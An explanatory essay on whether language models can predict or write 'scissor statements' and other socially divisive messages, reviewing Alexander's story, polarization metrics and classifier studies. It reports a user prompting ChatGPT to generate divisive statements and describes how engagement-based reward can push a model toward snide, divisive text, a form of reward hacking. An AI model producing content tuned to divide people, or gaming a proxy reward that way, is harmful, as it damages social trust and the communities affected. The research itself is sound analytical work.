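# Can Language Models Predict or Generate Content That Maximizes Social Division?

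## The idea of a machine that finds divisive statements

A divisive message pushes groups of people further apart in their opinions or in their feelings toward each other. Politicians and newspapers have long looked for such messages, mostly by instinct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might be able to predict how opposed groups will react to a message, and might also be able to write divisive messages themselves.

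The best-known version of this fear is "Sort By Controversial", a short story that a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 October 2018. The title refers to an option on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, that lists the most disputed posts first. In the story, a company trains a neural network to predict which posts will be controversial because, the narrator explains, "controversy sells" (text printed with the audio version, Alexander 2021). An employee called Shiri runs the network on an archive of 1.7 billion comments, and it produces controversial-sounding scenarios about American politics, which the team then tries on themselves.

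In a scene that Boing Boing reprinted, the network outputs a statement about how the company should build its software. The statement describes a plan that combines every bad design technique the narrator knows, so he thinks it is plainly false and assumes there is a bug. Shiri thinks it describes more or less what the company is already doing. He suspects her English is the problem. They go next door to two senior programmers. Blake finds the statement stupid but David finds it perfectly sensible, and soon all four are fighting.

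Alexander calls such a sentence a scissor statement. Some people find it obviously true, others find it obviously false, and the two groups fight when they discover that they disagree. It has no effect on someone who reads it alone, off a list. The narrator later believes that somebody is deliberately releasing scissor statements into public life, and he flees to the woods with a gun.

People still use the term from Alexander's story, but more loosely. The LessWrong forum entry *scissors statements* defines one as a sentence "selected to cause incendiary disagreements", which many people dispute sharply and care about a lot. Gizmodo's *Scissor Statements* describes an idea that one audience finds ridiculous and another finds plausible. Neither definition requires what happens in the story, where each reader thinks there is nothing to dispute and is surprised when others disagree. Any ordinary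 wedge issue, which people can find without a neural network, therefore meets the looser definitions.

### What in the story can be tested

Reddit does attach a "controversiality" marker to posts that receive many upvotes and many downvotes, as *X-Posts Explained* describes, and researchers can train a program to predict it. But the marker measures less than the story's machine would need. A comment about a football referee can get five hundred votes each way and be forgotten by morning. The votes also don't identify the voters' groups, so a split vote may reflect two hostile camps or a thousand people with unrelated tastes.

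Experiments could test other parts of the plot, such as whether a program that predicts controversy can also help write controversial text, whether readers on both sides think a given sentence is beyond dispute, and whether they like each other less after talking about it. The strength of the effect and how precisely it is targeted look like pure fiction. In the story, a network trained on strangers' comments finds the one sentence that will split four particular colleagues, two against two, over their own code.

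Readers on the discussion site MetaFilter raised sharper objections in the thread *Sort By Controversial* (2019). One complained that a single statement capable of causing societal collapse would give human language "nearly supernatural abilities". Another mocked as circular the idea of training a program on historical controversies and then gasping when it produces them. The second objection is a fair criticism of both the plot and the method, because a test of prediction has to use disputes the program has not already seen.

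A commenter called runcibleshaw thought the story had cause and effect backwards. In this view, a controversial headline sets off a disagreement that already existed. Another commenter, kewb, added that each such division has its own history, so it is a mistake to look for a property that divisive sentences share. If that is right, a machine would have to study those histories rather than the sentences themselves.

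The objection seems to prove less than intended. Peanuts are dangerous only to people with a peanut allergy, but a doctor who knows the patient can still predict the reaction. Divisiveness might likewise depend on the audience and the year, yet be predictable by a program that knows enough about both. The objection does weaken the idea that a sentence could divide any audience.

Another MetaFilter reader said a genuine scissor statement would have to be a political version of the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold, and would have to cut across existing ideologies. The reader could not imagine one. *Scissors Statements for President?*, a later post that applies the term to election candidates, offers a toy model of how such a thing might arise, though its author says they are unsure of it. Suppose people differ in what they fail to notice. One candidate looks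 acceptable to anyone with a blind spot about issue A, and the rival looks acceptable to anyone with a blind spot about issue B. When voters talk, each is baffled that the other could overlook something so obvious.

A choir could split in the same way over whether to rehearse in the school hall or the church. Singers who never notice acoustics see no problem with the hall, and singers who never notice the length of the walk see no problem with the church, so each half thinks the other is being perverse. A model could cause such a split without any special wording, by finding a proposal whose drawbacks one group overlooks and whose benefits the other overlooks. In principle, a program could search for such proposals.

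### The earlier essay

Alexander had already made part of this argument in a non-fiction essay, *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014). The essay, which the New Statesman reprinted as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics* (Alexander, 2015), begins with the animal-rights group PETA, which offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat. The offer made people furious and got everyone talking about PETA, while a more careful charity, Vegan Outreach, remained obscure. Alexander argues that you show your friends your loyalty by backing a doubtful cause, since anyone would back one that everybody accepts. Disputed cases therefore spread, and activists and journalists who want attention end up focusing on them without anyone planning it. He ends by imagining that this process leads to "a well-tuned machine" that searches the world for the most controversial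 issues and makes sure nobody can talk about anything else.

His evidence is mostly striking cases, plus page views from his own blog, where posts about charity got the fewest views and posts he expected to regret got the most. This is suggestive, but cases chosen because they were famous can't show how many controversial stories attracted little attention. The machine in the essay is also a metaphor for the media as a whole, though four years later he reimagined it as a piece of software.

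### An attempt with ChatGPT

By 2024 anyone could try to build a machine that finds divisive statements, using a language model. A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. After "the lake is too cold to", it might give "swim" a high probability and "photograph" a low one. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns these probabilities from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many arguments and people's reactions to them.

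A LessWrong member checked that ChatGPT had information about Alexander's story, asked it for scissor statements, and posted the results as *Real Life Sort by Controversial*. ChatGPT produced political statements with matching sample tweets, then a set aimed at LessWrong readers. The author found it "scary to realise how easy it is to do this".

Most of the readers who commented on the statements were unimpressed. Several said the model had just taken one side in well-known controversies and used obnoxious language. Phrases like "intellectually lazy" made the statements provocative, and without them there was little to fight about. One reader noticed that all the political statements favoured the left. Another found the set written for LessWrong "kinda boring" because they already agreed with most of it. The author then spent an hour trying to sharpen one statement, by then a five-sentence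 paragraph, and reported that it didn't get much sharper.

The complaint about boredom is weak because, in the story, a scissor statement on a list is supposed to look trivially true. A reader who shrugs and agrees is reacting as Alexander's narrator would. The test is whether somebody else finds the same sentence absurd, and nobody in the thread ran it. The readers were one community and knew what they were looking at, and no one measured whether any two groups ended up further apart. The stronger complaint is that readers recognised the topics at once, whereas a true scissor statement should not look like a controversy.

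The model was also old. The author thought it was GPT-3.5, which was already well behind the best models of the time, though another reader got GPT-4 to comply as well. The episode is very weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 could do, and better evidence of how easily people mistake rude text for divisive text.

### Reward, engagement and two kinds of polarization

One commenter blamed the weak results on the last stage of chatbot training. After the model has learned to predict text, the company has it write answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, often comes from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from a second program that imitates those people. The commenter guessed that hurried raters approve of familiar stereotypes, so the model learned to produce them. Even if that guess is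 wrong, a model can learn to earn high scores without doing the task well.

Suppose anglers and swimmers share a village lake, and a model that writes notices for the village website is rewarded for the number of replies it gets. A polite notice gets 2 replies and a snide one gets 10. If the model writes the polite notice nine times in ten, its average reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If it writes each half the time, the average is 6. Training for replies therefore pushes the model toward the snide notice, even though the reward contains no term for hostility. The number of replies is a proxy objective, an easily counted quantity that stands in for what the village actually wanted, such as a well-informed public.

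Engagement means the recorded reactions to a post, including likes, shares, replies and viewing time. Engagement counts usually don't distinguish delight from fury. Alexander's essay gives the example of Tumblr, a blogging site that at the time did not let users comment on a post. Anyone who wanted to object had to republish the whole post to their own followers with the objection underneath. In his invented feud between *Doctor Who* fans and people who share kitten pictures, every insult reaches the other camp because the people it offends republish it.

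Polarization can mean two things. Ideological polarization is the distance between groups' positions on issues. If anglers would allow two hours of swimming a day and swimmers want six, they are four hours apart, and a message that moves them to one and seven widens the distance to six. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. The village equivalent would be anglers and swimmers who have stopped greeting each other in the shop, even though the hours each group wants haven't changed.

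In real disputes too, people can agree on a policy while relations between them get worse. Alexander looks at American polls from around the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown in 2014. After months of bitter argument, about 90 per cent of people supported body cameras for police, including 79 per cent of Republicans. Over the same months, the public's rating of race relations fell ten points, to its lowest in twenty years. Alexander blames the controversy for the fall, but polls taken before and after can't establish that, because the shooting and the protests themselves might have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, a study that records only opinions may miss most of the damage.

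### Six premises

The worry about a real scissor machine bundles together several claims, and they could easily have different fates. Spelled out, they are:

1. Divisiveness is a measurable property of a message. Given data on how anglers and swimmers reacted to two notices, two researchers should be able to agree on which notice divided them more.
2. A model can predict it before exposure, from the text and some knowledge of the audience, without first showing the message to anyone.
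3. What divides also spreads. People pass on the messages that set groups against each other more than they pass on comparable messages that don't.
4. Seeing a divisive message makes people more divided. If runcibleshaw is right about flashpoints, a message might reveal a great deal of hostility and add almost none.
5. Optimizing for attention or persuasion leads models to such messages, even when nobody asks for them, as in the case of the village website.
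6. Search and distribution at scale would go beyond what people, and the feeds that choose which posts they see, already produce.

A MetaFilter commenter called wildblueyonder proposed a shorter argument: some ways of framing a discussion make it tribal, some of those also draw high engagement, and some systems and people have an incentive to find and amplify them. The commenter thought none of this was controversial. That may be so, but the argument doesn't address whether anyone can predict which framings will have these effects, or whether the framings change readers.

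Not every version of the worry requires all six. A saboteur who wants to cause a quarrel can aim at division directly and pay for distribution, so it hardly matters whether divisive messages spread on their own or whether models trained to win attention happen to find them. But he needs to know which messages will work, and those messages have to change people. A company that only wants clicks has nearly the opposite requirements. It doesn't have to predict or even measure division, because it can use reply counts to search for messages, but the messages that win attention have to be the ones that divide people.

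Both versions depend on the last premise, which is easy to overlook because the first five already sound alarming. Tumblr users had no language model in 2014, yet by Alexander's account they were already posting more outrage than they could read. A machine that only matched them would add little. To add more, it would have to find divisive messages that people miss, or reach readers who don't already see such messages.

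## What makes a message divisive, and how that is measured

Researchers can test the first premise, that divisiveness is measurable, only if they agree on what "divisive" means. Several related words are easy to confuse with it.

A controversial message splits opinion, but not necessarily along group lines. For *ControversialQA*, Wang, Zhu and Yang (2023) collected nearly 10,000 questions from Reddit, each with a well-liked answer and the answer that split the votes most. In one of the disputed answers, someone complained about getting gift cards for Christmas. In another, someone called the fourth season of *Breaking Bad* boring. People argue about these things, but their opinions don't sort them into groups that a message could set against each other.

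A partisan message takes a side, but it isn't necessarily divisive. In a village where anglers and swimmers share a lake, swimmers may barely react to "Vote for the anglers' candidate" because they expected it. A neutral announcement that the village can afford either a fishing jetty or a diving platform might cause far more conflict. Extreme messages can even unite people, as when both groups object to a proposal to drain the lake. A persuasive message needn't be divisive either. If a leaflet about cold water convinces everyone in the village to want an hour less swimming a day, the two groups remain exactly as far apart as before.

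Toxicity is probably the most common proxy for divisiveness. Researchers call a message toxic if it contains insults, swearing or personal attacks, but such a message isn't necessarily divisive. For example, anglers and swimmers would both condemn abuse aimed at the village's much-loved lifeguard. A courteous request to close the lake to swimmers on Saturdays could divide them, even though it isn't toxic.

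Similarly, a real post's toxicity is a weak guide to the toxicity of its comments. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, ran a toxicity detector on 1.44 million Reddit posts and up to ten comments on each. About 8 per cent of the posts were toxic, but 53 per cent drew at least one toxic comment. Only 6 per cent did both, so nearly nine in ten of the posts that drew toxic comments were not toxic themselves. Because a single toxic comment was enough to count, the researchers also averaged the toxicity of each post's comments. That average had a correlation of only 0.26 with the post's own toxicity, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank posts identically.

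Seckin and colleagues also trained a program to estimate how likely people are to argue about a post. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with toxic replies, and they conclude that a post's controversy predicts abusive replies better than abuse in the post itself does. The two correlations aren't quite comparable, because the 0.48 uses a second program's predictions of the replies, while the 0.26 for abusive posts uses replies people wrote. One post, which asked what gun laws could satisfy both supporters and opponents of gun control, was in the 99th percentile for controversy but only the 30th for expected toxic replies. Another, which insulted everyone who opposes gun control, was in the 98th percentile for controversy and the 95th for expected toxic replies. The two posts are probably not equally divisive, but neither score can confirm this, because nobody asked people on the two sides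 what they thought.

### The response gap and the polarizing effect

The simplest way to ask them is to show both groups the message and compare their average reactions. The difference is the response gap:

response gap = |mean reaction of group A − mean reaction of group B|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If anglers give a notice 8 out of 10 on average and swimmers give it 2, the response gap is 6.

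This measures what people think of the message. It doesn't reveal whether the message did anything to them. For that, a researcher needs some anglers and swimmers who never saw the notice, preferably chosen by lot, and has to ask everyone about the underlying issue:

polarizing effect = gap after exposure − gap without exposure

Here are three invented notices. The villagers rate each one out of 10 and then say how many hours of swimming they would allow per day. Among villagers who have read no notice, anglers say two hours and swimmers say six, a gap of four.

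| Notice | Average rating: anglers, swimmers | Response gap | Hours wanted after reading: anglers, swimmers | Polarizing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Swimmers should pay for new fish" | 8, 2 | 6 | 1, 7 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| "Paint the boathouse purple" | 5, 5 | 0 | 2, 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| "Two hours of swimming is plenty" | 9, 1 | 8 | 2, 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Half the anglers love the purple boathouse and half hate it, and the swimmers are split the same way, so the disagreement is within the groups rather than between them. The notice about two hours has the largest response gap of the three messages, but it changes nobody's mind because it only restates the existing quarrel. The demand for fish money has a smaller response gap, but it is the only message that increases the division between the groups.

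The MetaFilter commenter who thought controversial headlines merely set off old disagreements was, in these terms, predicting large response gaps and small polarizing effects. Proving the commenter wrong would require comparing people who had read the headlines with people who hadn't, because data about reactions to the headlines alone couldn't show whether reading them increased division.

The polarizing effect can also be written another way. Let S be the average number of hours that swimmers want and A the average that anglers want, with 1 for people who read the notice and 0 for people who didn't. Then:

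(S₁ − A₁) − (S₀ − A₀) = (S₁ − S₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

The left side is the gap after exposure minus the gap without it. The right side is the notice's effect on swimmers minus its effect on anglers, which statisticians call an interaction effect. For the demand for fish money it is (7 − 6) − (1 − 2) = 2. So a message polarizes on this measure only if it affects the two groups differently, and the cold-water leaflet, which moved everyone down by an hour, scores zero. (The equation assumes that swimmers still want more hours than anglers afterwards. If a notice somehow made the groups swap positions, the gap would be the same size as before, even though everybody had moved.)

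Measuring interaction effects requires larger samples than measuring average effects. With two groups of equal size, the uncertainty in the difference between a message's effects on each group is twice the uncertainty in its average effect, so a study needs about four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely. An experiment large enough to show that a message persuades people may therefore be much too small to show that it polarizes them.

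The difference between the two camps' averages can miss a change in feelings when each camp rates the other. Suppose each rates the other at 6 out of 10 for warmth before a nasty notice and at 4 after it. Affective polarization has grown, but the difference is zero both times. The formula works if everyone rates the same target. If the whole village rates anglers, for example, the anglers' average rating might stay at 8 while the swimmers' drops from 6 to 4, which widens the gap from 2 to 4.

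A survey of Twitter users found a large gap in how Democrats and Republicans responded to messages, but no detectable polarizing effect. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, studied the system now called Community Notes, in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate the corrections. The researchers randomly assigned people to see such posts with or without a note, and asked a separate group whether the notes were helpful. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats said they were, compared with about half of Republicans. Yet the notes made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading posts, and this effect did not differ significantly between the parties. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that the 30-point gap in approval meant the notes were driving the parties apart.

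### Counting votes

Most people who study online controversy have no survey and no comparison group. They have votes. Reddit's "controversial" ordering, the one Alexander named his story after, ranks posts by this formula, which Wang and colleagues give with a reference to Reddit's published code:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count ÷ larger count)

A post with 50 votes each way scores 100¹ = 100. A version of the code that the programmer jan-krueger (2017) posted online in *Reddit's Score* also sets the score to zero if a post has no upvotes or no downvotes. A commenter on *getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, which applies the formula to the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated that a post with 50 upvotes scores 1.08 with one downvote, 1.17 with two, and only 2.27 with ten.

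Because the ratio is an exponent, the score depends heavily on how evenly the votes are split. A post with 8,000 upvotes and 2,000 downvotes scores 10, and so does a post with five of each. The score can therefore be low even when two groups of unequal size completely disagree. If 80 swimmers all vote one way on a notice and 20 anglers all vote the other, the response gap is as large as it can be, but the Reddit score is 100^0.25, or about 3.2. If the same hundred people split evenly over purple paint, with no difference between the camps, the score is 100, so the formula ranks the paint as more divisive than the notice.

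Reddit marks comments as controversial by a separate rule. According to *Controversial information spreads faster and further in Reddit* (2020), a comment needs at least seven votes and a vote ratio between 0.4 and 0.6. *Topo Goes Political* (2025) used a looser rule for posts, counting anything from 30 to 70 per cent upvotes as controversial. An item with 65 per cent upvotes would be controversial under the second cutoff but not the first. *Something's Brewing!* (2019) describes how Reddit also adds noise to its vote counts and hides the true totals, so the researchers had to query each post ten times and discard those whose percentage varied by more than five points.

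A downvote may not mean disagreement. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post reported downvoting only things that should never have been written, and often upvoting posts they disagreed with. Many of the posts the author listed as the forum's most controversial were criticisms of organizations, norms or particular people, rather than the common partisan topics the author had expected. Those criticisms may have split the forum into camps, or they may just have been badly written and bothered some readers more than others.

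### Learning who disagrees with whom

The rating model behind Community Notes gets around one of these problems, because it works out the camps from the votes. Wojcik and colleagues predict each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program works out the viewpoints from the ratings alone. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until its predictions fit the ratings people gave, so raters who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. The predicted rating goes up when a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down when the signs are opposite.

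Suppose anglers have a viewpoint of +0.5, swimmers have a viewpoint of −0.5, and both are equally lenient. A note with a viewpoint of 0.8 gains 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in its predicted rating from anglers and loses 0.4 in its predicted rating from swimmers, so the predicted response gap is 0.8. A note with a viewpoint of zero gets the same predicted rating from both groups, however good or bad it is. The model thus distinguishes notes that people dislike in general from notes that only one side dislikes, which a count of downvotes can't do.

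However, the split between the two terms is partly a design choice. The fitting procedure penalizes large values, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on general helpfulness five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and a note earns a high helpfulness score only if raters with different viewpoints like it. In the 2022 version, a score of 0.40 was enough for Twitter to show the note to everyone. X uses these numbers to find notes that both sides accept, but they also identify the notes that divide the two sides.

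There may also be more than two sides. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. When they tested it on ratings held back from a more recent set, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no viewpoint term, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. Adding a third hardly helped. They interpreted the main axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second label is a guess based on the topics furthest out on that axis, though in a further test, viewpoints learned from other topics did help predict how people rated notes on COVID and Ukraine.

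When division is measured on two axes, the most divisive topic depends on the axis. Of the ten topics in the study, notes about immigration split raters most sharply between left and right, but hardly split them at all on the other axis. Notes about Ukraine and Russia are only mildly divisive on the left-right axis, closer to notes about scams than to notes about elections, but they divide people strongly on the other axis. A researcher with only the one-axis model would mistake many of them for uncontroversial notes.

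Even with two axes, the model measures only differences in how people rate notes. It has no comparison group of people who never saw the notes, so its viewpoint numbers can't show that a note pushed anyone further apart.

### Labelling the words

Votes and ratings arrive only after people have seen a message, so to judge a text sooner, researchers ask people or language models to label it. *Detecting Divisive Language* (He, Li and colleagues) defines divisive language as language that explains a political or social disagreement by the group identity of those involved. "The committee cut swimming hours because the water is low" would not count, but "the committee cut swimming hours because that's what anglers are like" would.

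They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, label 10,000 YouTube comments from the last weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign, then trained smaller models on those labels. On 400 comments that people had labelled independently, the best of these models matched 82.7 per cent of the human labels. One of the smaller models matched 53.5 per cent before training. The definition is therefore clear enough for a program to learn, which gives some support to the premise.

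But the labels describe a comment's wording, and readers may divide over its context. The comment "That Judge needs to be removed from the courts" is listed as non-divisive, which is correct by the definition because it mentions no social group. If the judge had just ruled against one party's candidate, the comment might still produce a very large response gap.

He and colleagues argue that toxicity labels miss a lot of polarizing language. They cite Susanto and colleagues (2025), who report that many polarizing Indonesian posts contain no abuse and vice versa, but their own experiment doesn't add to this evidence because it compares only versions of their own classifier and never runs a toxicity detector on the same comments. Wang and colleagues tested whether controversy, meaning split votes on Reddit answers, correlated with existing programs' labels for hate, offensiveness, irony, emotion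 and sentiment, and with human judgments of sentiment on 500 question-and-answer pairs. None of the labels correlated strongly with controversy. Together with the posts that drew abuse without containing any, this makes a decent case against using rudeness to measure division.

In *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules*, Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2026) score a tweet and its reply together. A language model judges the stance and emotion of each and whether the two agree, and fixed rules turn those judgments into a score from 0 to 10. An angry argument between opposite sides gets 8, while an emotional exchange between two people who agree gets 10, on the theory that they increase each other's hostility with nobody there to object.

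That theory may be right, but under it two anglers complaining about swimmers would score higher than an open argument between an angler and a swimmer, even if no swimmer heard the complaints. Even calm agreement between allies gets a 6, while polite disagreement between people on opposite sides gets a 4. The researchers based these scores on their own judgment of which conversations are unhealthy. A response gap can't be used to check them, because measuring it requires reactions from both sides.

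### What the most divisive message would be

Suppose researchers tell a program to find the message with the largest response gap, with agreement rated from 0 to 10. The program could choose "I would rather fish than swim". If anglers agree completely and swimmers disagree completely, the gap is 10, the maximum. But this would be an unusual scissor statement, because nobody would fight about it.

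The polarizing effect is a better target, but it has a maximum only once somebody has fixed several other things, including the outcome. The notice that most widens the gap over swimming hours may not be the one that stops people greeting each other in the shop. Even on a single question, "more divided" can mean several things. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compares political attitudes in 155 countries and measures how widely opinions were spread, whether they formed two clusters, and whether people's positions on one subject went along with their positions on others. The three measures ranked countries almost independently of one another. A message that gathers opinion at two poles could rank first on one measure and very low on another.

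The population and the moment matter just as much, because a message that divides one group may not divide another, or the same group at a different time. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares Community Notes before and after March 2022, when the rule favouring notes with support from both sides came in. Afterwards, the viewpoint scores of both contributors and notes were less divided. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the rule caused the change, and different people may have been taking part. Whatever the cause, a ranking of the most divisive notes from 2021 might not have still held in 2023.

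Finally, nobody can test every possible sentence, so the program can pick only the most divisive of the messages somebody thought to try. It may not even pick that one, because choosing the highest of many uncertain measurements favours messages whose scores were raised by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 notices that have no effect, and chance typically shifts each measurement by half an hour, the top notice will seem to widen the gap by about 1.6 hours. If the researcher then tested that notice on a new set of anglers and swimmers, its measured effect would fall to around zero.

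## Predicting controversy from the text of a message

The second premise is that a model can predict how divisive a message will be before anyone has seen it. The simplest approach is to give a program only the text. Most such programs are classifiers, which sort items into classes such as "controversial" and "not controversial".

A classifier learns from old posts and the reactions they got. Suppose a village website has 1,000 old notices, and the editor labels the ones that split the vote. The program turns each notice into a list of numbers, which might be counts of how often each word appears. Newer programs use a language model to produce several hundred numbers that reflect the meaning of the text. The program then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the notice will split the vote. Like the rating model behind Community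 Notes, it starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them until its probabilities fit the editor's labels as closely as possible. If notices that mention the jetty usually split the vote, "jetty" ends up with a large weight.

But "jetty" might have a large weight only because the village spent May fighting about a jetty. If the editor tests the program on notices picked at random from the same year, many of them will mention the jetty too, and the program will score very well. When the village starts arguing about ducks in August, the program will have learned nothing about ducks. A fair test of whether the program can predict new quarrels uses notices written after all the training notices, and includes subjects that the training notices never mentioned.

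### Early tests on Reddit

In *Something's Brewing!* (2019), Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee ran an early test on about 15,000 posts from six Reddit communities, including AskMen, AskWomen and groups about fitness and personal finance. Within each community, they ranked posts by their share of upvotes, labelled the bottom quarter controversial and the top quarter non-controversial, and discarded the rest. The two groups were the same size, so random guessing would be right half the time.

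Using only the title and text of a post, the best programs correctly predicted whether it would be controversial 64 to 68 per cent of the time. These programs used BERT, an early language model from Google. Programs that used hand-picked features such as length, question marks and swearing were right only 52 to 62 per cent of the time. Adding the time of posting to the BERT programs improved their accuracy slightly, but adding the author's identity as well didn't improve it further.

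Early comments helped more. In AskMen, comments from the first 15 minutes significantly improved the predictions, and in five of the six communities the predictions improved within three hours. Most of the improvement came from the content of the comments, rather than from how fast they arrived or how the replies branched.

What the programs learned from comments in one group was less useful in another, though. Using an hour of comments, a program trained on AskMen was right about AskMen posts 65.6 per cent of the time, while one trained on AskWomen was right about them only 55.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The speed and branching of replies predicted controversy much more consistently across groups, but they can't be used until someone has replied. The link between wording and controversy varied by group. For example, "my parents" was associated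 with controversy in the personal finance group and with its absence in the relationships group.

Even the 64 to 68 per cent probably overstates how well the programs would forecast controversy. Hessel and Lee chose their test posts at random instead of using later ones, and they removed the hardest cases by discarding the middle half of the posts. But BERT is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

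In *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online*, Beel, Xiang and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a divisive topic doesn't guarantee a contentious conversation, since people can have a good discussion about gun control. They took about 3,100 Reddit threads on abortion, climate change and gun control, and trained a separate model for each topic to pick out the threads with mixed votes, so that the topic itself couldn't serve as a clue. Their fullest BERT-based models, which used the post, all the comments and information about the participants, were right 72 per cent of the time on abortion, 77 per cent on climate change and 74 per cent on gun control.

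They also report that the programs reached 88 per cent of their peak accuracy after the first fifth of the comments. This is a modest result, because the peak was 77 per cent and 88 per cent of that is about 68 per cent, roughly what Hessel and Lee's programs achieved from the post alone.

Some of the clues were tied to particular events. In the gun threads, one sign of contention was that participants came from Aurora, Colorado, where a gunman killed 12 people in 2012. That clue would not help with a shooting somewhere else. The results also depended heavily on how contention was defined. When Beel and colleagues used the ratio of positive to negative words instead of votes, even strong models did no better than chance.

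### Recognizing an old quarrel

A researcher can now describe what to look for and have a language model score text without thousands of labelled examples. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate transcripts of American television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three trained assistants also rated 250 segments of about five minutes each. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the assistants' average ratings, and matched the assistants' ratings about as well as those matched one another. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with labels that other researchers had collected for an earlier study.

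The method also did well on segments broadcast after GPT-4o's training data ended, which the model can't have memorized, with a correlation of 0.94. An older kind of program, which had learned each party's typical phrases from speeches in Congress, had a correlation of 0.85 on congressional speeches but only 0.225 on television news.

Nor was GPT-4o just reacting to the subject. The broadcasters ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to neutral on every topic Dutta and colleagues examined, including abortion and immigration, while Fox News and MSNBC did not. (For most of the 3.5 million segments, the scores came from a smaller program trained to imitate GPT-4o.)

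So a language model can identify which side a piece of news favours about as well as a trained person can. But the assistants were judging slant, which isn't the same as divisiveness, and nobody asked Republican and Democratic viewers how they reacted. GPT-4o was also trained on a huge amount of text about what American liberals and conservatives think of immigration. It was trained on much less about what anglers and swimmers think of a proposal to ban feeding the ducks, and the anglers and swimmers may not have formed opinions yet.

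Many controversy detectors rely on this kind of background knowledge. Seckin and colleagues tested their program, which scored Reddit posts for controversy, against their own labels of whether a comment "mentions a topic that people are likely to argue about". A program can do well on that test by using the fact that people argue about guns. The researchers argue that their score also picks up differences in wording. It may, but the test can't show that the score predicts new disputes.

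A saboteur doesn't need a model to know that people argue about guns. The machine in Alexander's story was frightening because it found a divisive sentence about software design, which nobody would have listed as a hot topic. Models seem to have trouble predicting such departures from the usual lines of disagreement. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that models playing politicians struggled to predict when members of centrist parties would vote against their own group.

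Even classifying existing messages is hard when the categories are subtle. *Old but Gold* (Bassi, Marino and colleagues, 2025) tested how well programs could sort replies to YouTube comments about immigration by whether each reply agreed with the previous comment and whether it was constructive or destructive. The best language model got an F1 score of 55.1 out of 100, and a conventional classifier got 60.6. F1 combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

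The conventional classifier had trained on labelled comments, and its two most useful inputs came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so its better result doesn't show that older methods are superior. The two human annotators agreed only modestly, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which makes it hard to fault a program for failing to match the labels.

### Predicting that people will disagree

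A more direct test is to ask a model how people will split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, used texts that several people had already labelled, for instance as hateful or not. The models had to estimate what share of people, p, would say yes. The researchers measured disagreement as

disagreement = p × (1 − p)

which is 0.25 when people split evenly, 0.09 when nine in ten agree and zero when everyone does. They then calculated how well the predicted disagreement correlated with the real disagreement.

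The best correlations without worked examples ranged from 0.18, for whether a post expressed an ambiguous emotion, to 0.46, for hate speech. On four of the five datasets, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels did better, reaching 0.55 on hate speech. On the fifth, which concerned the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the small models' correlation was close to zero.

Models trained to reason through problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary chat models on texts where people strongly disagreed. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where a reasoning model and a chat model made different predictions. In 85 per cent of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling instructions and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way. The chat models improved when told to think step by step, so reasoning itself may not be the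 problem. The researchers suspect that training on questions with one right answer makes a model worse at predicting a range of answers.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) still concludes that language models' answers vary less than people's do. *VASTU* (2026) tested a related skill and found that models given a description of a Reddit community struggled to predict whether a comment would reach its top 5 per cent for upvotes.

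The wording of a message may reveal little about whether it will be controversial. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether features of a text were associated with disagreement among the people labelling it. Of the features tested, including hedging, only length had a statistically significant association, and longer texts had more disagreement. This is mild support for kewb, the MetaFilter commenter who doubted that divisive sentences have anything in common. The support is only mild because disagreement between research assistants over a label is different from hostility between social groups.

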